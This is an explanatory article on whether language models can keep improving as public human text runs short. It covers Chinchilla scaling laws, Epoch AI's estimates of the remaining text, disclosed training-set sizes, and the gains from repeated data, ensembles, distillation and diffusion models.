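# Whether AI can keep improving on scarce text, more compute and user feedback, without new architectures

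## How language models are trained and what "new architecture" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Repeating this produces answers, essays and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Since about 2018, developers have improved them mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computation. But the public stock of human writing is finite, and researchers disagree about what happens when it runs short. Some expect the present kind of model to keep improving through repeated text, text written by models, user feedback, practice on problems whose answers a program can check, or simply more computation. Others think further progress needs a new design.

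### What happens in training

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they include common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random, and training sets their values.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts every parameter to make that token more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program then feeds in the true token, whatever the model guessed. Developers could use trillions of tokens of text because nobody has to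 label it: the correct answer is always the next token.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. A model with an overall loss of 2 is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

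After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given, which may not answer a question. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape the model's behaviour and skills. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts are scored and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and code, a program can score the attempts, for instance by running tests. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model writes several answers to one problem, a checker scores each +1 or −1, and training favours answers that score higher than others in the group.

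All of this costs compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For pretraining there is a handy approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations for N parameters. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

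C = 6ND

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage, but the omitted amount is small for the models discussed here.

### The Chinchilla law, and why starved models stall

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that one formula described the final losses fairly well:

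L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks only as D grows. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it.

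The formula's published constants were off because the original fitting program stopped too early and the paper rounded an exponent that needed more digits. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points read off a figure in the original paper and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These constants also have wide error bars (B is uncertain by more than half its value), so the losses below show the shape of the curve and shouldn't be read as measurements.

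Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Its predecessor Gopher cost roughly the same, but had four times the parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Here are both models, followed by some imaginary ones, with losses worked out from the refitted constants:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Network penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
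|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Same text, 10× the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| Same text, 100× the parameters | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Same text, unlimited parameters | ∞ | 1.4 trillion | ∞ | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
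| 10× the parameters and 10× the text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

With the text fixed, the text penalty stays constant. Each tenfold increase in parameters brings less than half the gain of the one before, and the loss approaches 1.892 without ever reaching it. The model in the last row uses the same compute as the 7-trillion-parameter model but splits it between network and text, and its loss is lower than a network of any size could reach on 1.4 trillion tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model with too little text for its size "data-limited" and one too small for its text "capacity-limited".

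These small differences in loss can matter a lot in use. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

If anything, the table understates how badly models do when text is scarce, because the law comes from runs in which the models were trained on most of their text about once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained increasingly large models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Under the standard recipe, the loss eventually rose as the models grew, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because the larger networks were fitting the quirks of their small training set.

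### Four times the compute, twice the text

For a fixed amount of compute C, doubling the parameters N means halving the text D, because C = 6ND. The split is best when moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The ideal amount of text therefore grows as C raised to the power α/(α+β). That power is 0.49 with the refitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54.

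With the exponent rounded to one half, the compute-optimal amount of text and number of parameters both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. The ratio of text to parameters therefore stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N². For Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, this yields about 70 billion parameters, which is its actual size.

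Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that the ideal amount of text grew only as C to the power 0.27, so four times the compute needed less than one and a half times the text. If that were right, a shortage of text would be much further off. Several large models of the time, including Gopher and GPT-3, were accordingly trained on around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the training schedules used in the earlier experiments. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of it to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the ones that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the small models they studied.

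The later rule has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They redid the fit under each interpretation and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. The exact formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that had less than half the original's error on one collection of training runs when predicting the loss on larger amounts of text.

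In practice, developers use far more text than the rule recommends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, Meta's model of that year, which was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount for its size. This is called overtraining, and it makes commercial sense because a smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it. By the refitted formula, the ideal model for the same training compute would have had about 246 billion parameters and a loss only 0.01 lower. Llama 3 70B is less than a third of that size, but it needed more training text.

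### Three things people mean by "new architecture"

Nearly all of these results come from one architecture, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (80 of them in Chinchilla). Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, compares every position in the passage with the others and mixes information between them, giving more weight to the ones that match best, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part is a small feed-forward network that transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for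 the next token. During training, a transformer processes all the positions in a passage at once, so it uses parallel hardware much better than the older recurrent networks, which had to process tokens one after another.

When somebody claims that progress needs a new architecture, they could mean at least three things:

1. Something has to replace the transformer, as the transformer replaced recurrent networks.
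2. The transformer can stay, but it needs an extra structural part, such as a lasting memory. The parameters of today's models normally stay fixed while people use them. A model can learn from examples in its prompt, but this changes none of its parameters, and the lesson is gone once the text is.
3. Progress needs some new algorithm, of any kind.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts instead of on the next token in somebody else's text. The layers, the attention and the number of parameters can stay the same, and the same software can run the model afterwards, so reinforcement learning is new only in the third sense. The same is true of most of what Kim and colleagues did about their overfitting models. They strengthened a standard penalty on large parameter values (to about 30 times its usual setting, for their largest models) and averaged the predictions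 of several networks. They estimate that the old recipe would have needed about five times as much text to match the result. Averaging does change what happens when the model runs, but they could then train a single ordinary network to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

The third sense is too loose to be useful, because every improvement in training would count as a new architecture, including those that people cite as proof that the transformer is good enough. From here on, "new architecture" means either a replacement for the transformer or a structural part added to it. The difference matters because a good argument for adding memory doesn't justify replacing attention.

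The boundary of the second sense is unclear. Hoffmann and colleagues listed two additions to the plain transformer: retrieval, where the network looks things up in a store of text, and mixture-of-experts, where each token passes through only some of the parameters. Both existed by 2022, so neither counts as new now. Many current systems also wrap the model in software that calls tools and saves notes to files, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness doesn't change the network, so it isn't a new architecture either.

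### The argument in premises

The case that the present approach is running out goes roughly like this:

1. Progress in language models came from scale.
2. Scale needs text.
3. Text is finite.
4. So further progress needs either substitutes for text or a new architecture.

The first premise is partly an empirical claim about the past. Kaplan and colleagues gave it strong early support when they found that varying a network's proportions, with the number of parameters fixed, changed the loss by only a few percent. But they mostly compared transformers with other transformers. Testing the premise properly requires estimating how much of the improvement since then came from compute and how much from better designs and training methods. It also requires evidence that a lower loss brought new abilities, since a lower loss is not useful in itself.

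There is little dispute that the supply of new public text will run short, but the date is uncertain. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projects that, if trends continue, developers will be training on roughly the whole public stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that scale needs fresh human text, which is also the weakest of the three. The square-root rule supports this premise: Kim and colleagues put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year, which by the rule requires twice as much text every year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. However, the rule covers only pretraining on text that the model reads about once, and it assumes that compute is the scarce resource. It doesn't cover how much a model gains from reading a text for the fourth time, or from a textbook written by another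 model. Nor does it cover reinforcement learning, where compute goes into the model's own attempts at problems. Whether scale needs fresh human text depends on the measured gains from repeated text, model-written text and reinforcement learning.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that further progress needs either substitutes for scarce text or a replacement for the transformer. The substitutes might be enough. Villalobos and colleagues, who take the shortage seriously, suggest text written by models, learning from other kinds of data and getting more out of each token. An argument for a new architecture has to show that such substitutes run out too, or that there is some ability they can't supply at any scale. One candidate is lasting learning after deployment.

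## How much human text is left

Most discussions of the shortage rely on one estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power, data and money going into AI. Villalobos and colleagues published it in 2022 and thoroughly revised it in 2024. The revised estimate of the useful stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central figure is about 20 times the training set of Llama 3 70B.

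### How Epoch AI got to 300 trillion

The revised estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Multiplying the number of pages by the average amount of text per page gives about 510 trillion tokens.

A lot of that is spam, menus, near-copies and machine-generated filler. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the total without making their models noticeably worse. Models can also keep learning from good text when trained on it several times (the next section covers how much), which the researchers count as multiplying the stock by two to five. The low ends of both ranges give 510 × 0.1 × 2, or about 100 trillion tokens, and the high ends give 510 × 0.4 × 5, or about 1,000 trillion. The geometric mean is a little over 300 trillion. The researchers used probability distributions instead of multiplying the ends of the ranges,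 but their result is about the same.

On these figures, there are between 50 and 200 trillion tokens of good text. The rest of the 300 trillion total comes from counting that text again when models train on it more than once.

The 2022 version instead estimated all the text on the internet in five ways, using, among other things, the output of popular platforms, recorded speech, and the contents of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from. The estimates ranged from 96 trillion to 146,000 trillion words, and Villalobos and colleagues trusted the high end least. They estimated high-quality text separately. In three well-known training sets, about half of the text was scraped web content and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text of these non-web types existed, assumed it would make up 30% to 50% of an ideal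 training set, and arrived at a total of 9 trillion words of high-quality text. At the rate training sets were growing, developers would use all of it by about 2024.

Llama 3 came out in 2024 with a training set larger than this supposed stock, and training sets have grown since. Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the revision. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than curated books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others had found that training on the same text several times does little harm, which raised it a further two- to fivefold. Together these findings moved the date from 2024 to 2028.

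The date moved by four years because researchers changed their minds about which text was usable, not because new text had turned up. They could change their minds again. The 10% to 40% range is probably the least certain number in the calculation, since it depends on filters that developers keep improving.

### When demand catches up

To estimate when human text will run short, Villalobos and colleagues made two projections of how much text the largest training runs will use and gave them equal weight. One extends the past growth of training sets. The other forecasts the compute available for the largest run and converts it into tokens using the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. This gives D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is compute in FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's, would use 13 trillion tokens. The forecast growth in compute slows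 over time because spending on a single run can't outgrow the economy, and they cap it at 1% of gross world product.

The median estimate is that a single training run will use the whole stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Overtraining would use up the stock of human text sooner. The stock would run out in 2027 if developers trained on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and in 2025 if they trained on a hundred times as many. The paper's model of revenues and costs suggests that hundredfold overtraining could be profitable under some conditions, though only small models such as Llama 3 8B came close to it at the time. No developer has disclosed a training set close to the size of the full stock, so the 2025 forecast, at least, looks wrong.

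Progress wouldn't stop on the crossing date either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding parameters alone can improve models as much as up to about a hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling, in which parameters and data grow together, before the gains level off.

The forecast also covers only public text written by people, so it excludes private messages, images, video and anything a model writes. It ignores improvements in training methods too. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about 60% a year. This is partly because newer methods let models learn more from the same text, but nobody knows how much of the fall that explains. They rule out paying people to write more text as too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost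 of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The crossing point, worked from Grok 4

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. If a developer trains on D tokens with r tokens per parameter, the model has D/r parameters, and the compute formula C = 6ND becomes:

C = 6D²/r

A model trained on 300 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, has 15 trillion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. (The 5 × 10²⁸ above is higher because it assumes 400 trillion tokens, and compute grows with the square of the text.) Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The crossing point requires 54 times as much. If the compute of the largest runs keeps growing four to five times a year, they will reach it 2.5 to 2.9 years after Grok 4, in the first half of 2028.

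Here is the same calculation for other ratios:

| Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 54 | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| 60 | 9.0 × 10²⁷ | 18 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 240 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

At 100 tokens per parameter, which is fivefold overtraining, the date is around the start of 2027.

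The size of the stock adds more uncertainty than the ratio does. At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last little more than a year after Grok 4, and 1,000 trillion would last at least four years. The starting point is also too high, because xAI used part of Grok 4's compute for reinforcement learning, which needs hardly any human text. If only half of that compute went to pretraining, every date in the table would be five or six months later. If developers keep shifting compute towards reinforcement learning, pretraining compute will grow more slowly than total compute, and the text will last even longer.

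Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, increase the demand for text. The compute formula counts only their active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through. The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* draws on measurements, published that January, of how much text these models need. When one parameter in eight is active, the compute-optimal run uses about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and when one in 32 is active, about six times as many. The table's 60 is three times Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and its 240 is six times 40, the ratio that Meta found best for a large Llama 3 model.

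On that basis, the essay calculates that a sparse model using 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl before any filtering. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens would supply half of that. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens, more than any plausible number of repeat passes could comfortably supply.

This is a long extrapolation from small experiments, and a developer short of text can train a sparse model on less and lose some efficiency. But most large open models are now sparse, so assuming 20 tokens per parameter probably makes the shortage look further off than it is.

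Readers of the essay disagreed about whether raw token counts mean much at this scale. One argued that huge training sets are already repetitive in substance, because twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation teach about as much physics as ten, and descriptions of 10,000 churches may amount to one lesson in how to analyse a church. Another replied that the world contains many rare things, and a fact that appears once in a hundred billion tokens is still hard to learn after trillions of them, so more text keeps helping even when most of it is familiar. Both can be right, and together the two arguments would explain why the text penalty in the Chinchilla law shrinks so slowly.

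### What developers have disclosed

Developers who release their models' parameters often say how many tokens they trained on. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 40 trillion, both in 2025. The Scout figure includes images and video. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a trillion-parameter model, gives 15.5 trillion. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives 28.5 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Four of the fully open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from another developer, share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

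The next table compares some of these with what the Chinchilla rule would recommend for the same compute:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens used | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens by the 20-to-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 trillion |
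| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 trillion |

All of them used three to six times as much text as the rule recommends. Sparsity explains some of the excess, and overtraining explains the rest. About one in 33 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters is active, and a ratio six times higher would raise the amount of text recommended for it to 14 trillion tokens.

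Yet the totals have stopped growing. To get from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion in 2028, training sets would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year and reach 77 trillion in 2026. The largest disclosed set is still the 40 trillion from spring 2025. A shortage of good text could explain this, but so could a shortage of compute, since these developers have far less of it than the leading American companies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, so its developer had no use for 77 trillion tokens. The Kimi team's latest model, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would have needed about 43 trillion tokens if the team kept K2's ratio of tokens to total parameters, though that is only a guess.

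The disclosed counts also overstate how much human text these models were trained on. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them, and totals can include several passes through the same pages. Counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can put several words into one token. The same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried.

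The leading closed laboratories, which have the most compute, generally don't report the size of their training sets. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their historical trend because OpenAI and Google hadn't reported these figures. Estimating them from compute doesn't help much, because the result depends on the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. If all of Grok 4's compute had gone on pretraining, the recommended amount of text would be 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 141 trillion at 240. The smaller amount would leave plenty of good text unused, but the larger might be most of it.

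This silence makes two well-known statements about the end of data hard to check. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, said that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as people knew it would end. He compared data to fossil fuel, saying that there is only one internet. A month later, Musk said that in 2024 AI companies had exhausted basically all human knowledge for training.

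Sutskever's point broadly fits Epoch AI's estimate, because compute is growing far faster than the supply of text. Musk's claim goes further. The largest training sets disclosed by then held only a fraction of the 50 to 200 trillion tokens of good text that Epoch estimates exist. He may have known of larger ones, or he may have meant that companies had already collected all the text they considered worth having.

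### Blocked sites, bought books and private archives

Epoch AI's estimate counts text that anyone can read online, including text that developers may not have permission to use. The need for text doubles about once a year, so halving the stock would bring the crossing date forward by about a year, and doubling it would delay the date by the same amount.

Websites have been restricting AI companies' access to their text, mostly through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may collect. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited the sites behind C4, a widely used training set drawn from Common Crawl. Within about a year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover over 5% of C4's tokens, and over 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sites. Counting terms of service as well, 45% of C4 was restricted. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which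 handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

If the same 45% applied to the whole stock and every developer obeyed, the date would be about ten months earlier. That's probably too pessimistic, since robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore, and blocking a site today doesn't remove the copies developers already have. The lasting loss is of new text, especially from the news sites and forums that developers most want.

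Copyright law has made some text expensive to use but hasn't ruled it out. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled in a suit that authors had brought against Anthropic. He found that training on books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for the future. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one pointed to a legal way of getting books. Anthropic had already used it, buying millions of books, many second-hand, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

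Scanning all the world's books would delay the point at which training sets match the stock of human text by roughly three to seven months. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports that Harvard's library has released 983,004 scanned volumes containing 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 tokens each. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million distinct books, which would hold 32 trillion tokens at Harvard's average. Epoch AI counts web text as two to five times its actual size because models can train on it more than once, and doing the same for books gives 64 to 160 trillion tokens. Books may be more useful than this suggests, because they are edited and long, but the delay would still be less than a year.

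Transcribed speech has added less so far. In April 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is about 12 billion tokens, or 0.004% of the stock. Licensing deals also add little new text. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its content, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Much of what these deals cover was already on the open web, so they mostly secure access that developers might otherwise lose.

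Better filtering may do more than any of these. For *GLM-5*, the developers trained a classifier to find pages with useful knowledge among those that standard filters had rated medium or low quality. They also increased their supply of unique code tokens by 28% with newer snapshots of code-hosting sites and more web pages containing code.

By far the largest reserve is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as much. But adding both to a generous estimate of the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get that much, because training on private messages would gravely breach privacy, social media posts are probably worse training text than web pages, and competing companies own the archives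 and have little reason to pool them.

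## Getting more from the same text

A developer who can't find more text can train on the same text again, as Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already assumes.

### What a second or tenth pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeating training data hurts performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens. In another test, scores on 19 language tasks began to drop only after about four passes.

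They then replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an "effective" number, D′. If a model reads U unique tokens once and then repeats them R times:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the best fit was about 15. With that value, the formula gives:

| Passes | Total worth, in passes over fresh text | Worth of the last pass |
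|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0% |

Epoch AI's allowance for repetition is cautious, since a factor of two to five corresponds to only two to six passes. Sixteen passes through the 50 to 200 trillion tokens of good text would be worth 500 to 2,100 trillion fresh tokens, if the formula held at that scale.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found they could replace up to half of the ordinary text with computer code without lowering scores on language tasks. Combined with four passes, that gives eight times as many usable tokens. Developers already train on a lot of code, though, so most have probably used up this gain.

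In the formula, the value of another pass can shrink towards zero but never below it, even though some of the models got worse with more passes. The loss of models trained for 44 passes rose partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula doesn't cover this, and they excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

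Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens of web text to try to find the lowest loss a developer could reach on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Under the standard recipe, their lowest loss before overfitting was 3.75.

The main remedy was much stronger weight decay, the standard penalty on large parameter values. After each adjustment, the training program shrinks every parameter by a small fraction. A parameter stays large only if the text repeatedly reinforces it, so the model keeps patterns that recur in many passages and gradually loses the quirks of a single passage. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the general term for techniques that discourage overfitting.

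The usual weight decay setting is 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for their two largest models. They tuned it together with the number of passes (8 or 16) and the size of each adjustment. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters N, in billions:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the size of the model roughly halves the gap between its loss and the limit of 3.43. The corresponding exponent in the Chinchilla law is about a third. But the loss is already within 0.04 of the limit at 1.4 billion parameters, according to the formula. The standard recipe would need an estimated 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43.

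Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 by averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and the text in a different order. With 300 million parameters per network, the loss approached 3.34 as the group grew, and three networks were enough to beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that a passage often contains several clues to the next token, but a single network tends to rely on one, and separately trained networks pick up different ones.

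The best settings for a model in a group differed from the best settings for a lone model. Members that made more passes over the data with weaker weight decay overfitted more individually, but they lowered the group's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging presumably cancels many of their separate mistakes.

Increasing both the number of networks and their size gave a limit of 3.17. The well-known 5.17-fold saving in text refers to this limit, which would require infinitely many networks of infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters and performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

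An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", removes most of that extra computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The best single model of that size had reached a loss of 3.57 without distillation. The ensemble reached 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A single 300-million-parameter teacher also produced a student better than itself, with a loss of about 3.43.

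The largest saving in data, which Kim and colleagues put at 17.5-fold, came from mathematics. They took Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta had already trained, and continued its training on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens.

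That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the 73-billion-token run used its original settings while Kim and colleagues tuned theirs. Much of the gain came from training in smaller batches, which raised the average for a single model on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Stronger weight decay didn't help here.

### When another pass does harm

Two papers from 2026 propose formulas that describe scarce text better than the 2023 one. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They count repeated tokens in full, as if they were fresh, and then add a penalty for overfitting:

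L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per unique token. At the usual weight decay, its coefficient, P, was about 0.023. After four passes, the penalty is therefore only 0.003 for a model with 20 unique tokens per parameter, but 0.07 for a model with one. Raising weight decay to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. A more detailed version of the formula, in which each extra pass does more harm than the one before, fits better still.

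The old and new formulas lead to opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes, with smaller models than the Chinchilla law suggests. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes once compute is plentiful. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training 950 million parameters for seven passes, based on the old formula, gave a loss of 2.96, while training 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, based on the new one, gave a lower loss of 2.88.

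They trace the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and that fitted their own single-pass runs poorly. With refitted constants, the old formula also favours larger models.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead predict the best loss that a model can reach after careful tuning, however many passes that takes. They used models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. Their formula, SoftQ, is:

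L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The Chinchilla law adds separate penalties for a small network and for too little text, so extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues found that extra text helped large models more. SoftQ reproduces this by combining the two shortages inside the brackets, where the worse one dominates, and ρ sets how strongly it dominates. When the researchers fitted the formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, while the Chinchilla and Muennighoff formulas both had errors above 0.03.

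In each of the new formulas, the value of repeated text depends on model size, so no single number of passes is safe for every model. The constants also vary a lot between experiments. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the old formula to their own runs, they got an R\* of about 8 with the usual weight decay and 14 with the stronger setting, compared with the original 15.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models learn by filling in gaps. The training program hides a random share of each passage's tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Each training pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task. To write, the model starts with a completely hidden passage and fills it in over several steps.

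*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary next-token models on up to 100 million unique tokens. The best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and then overfitted. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. For the diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes, and R\* was about 500, compared with 31 for the ordinary models.

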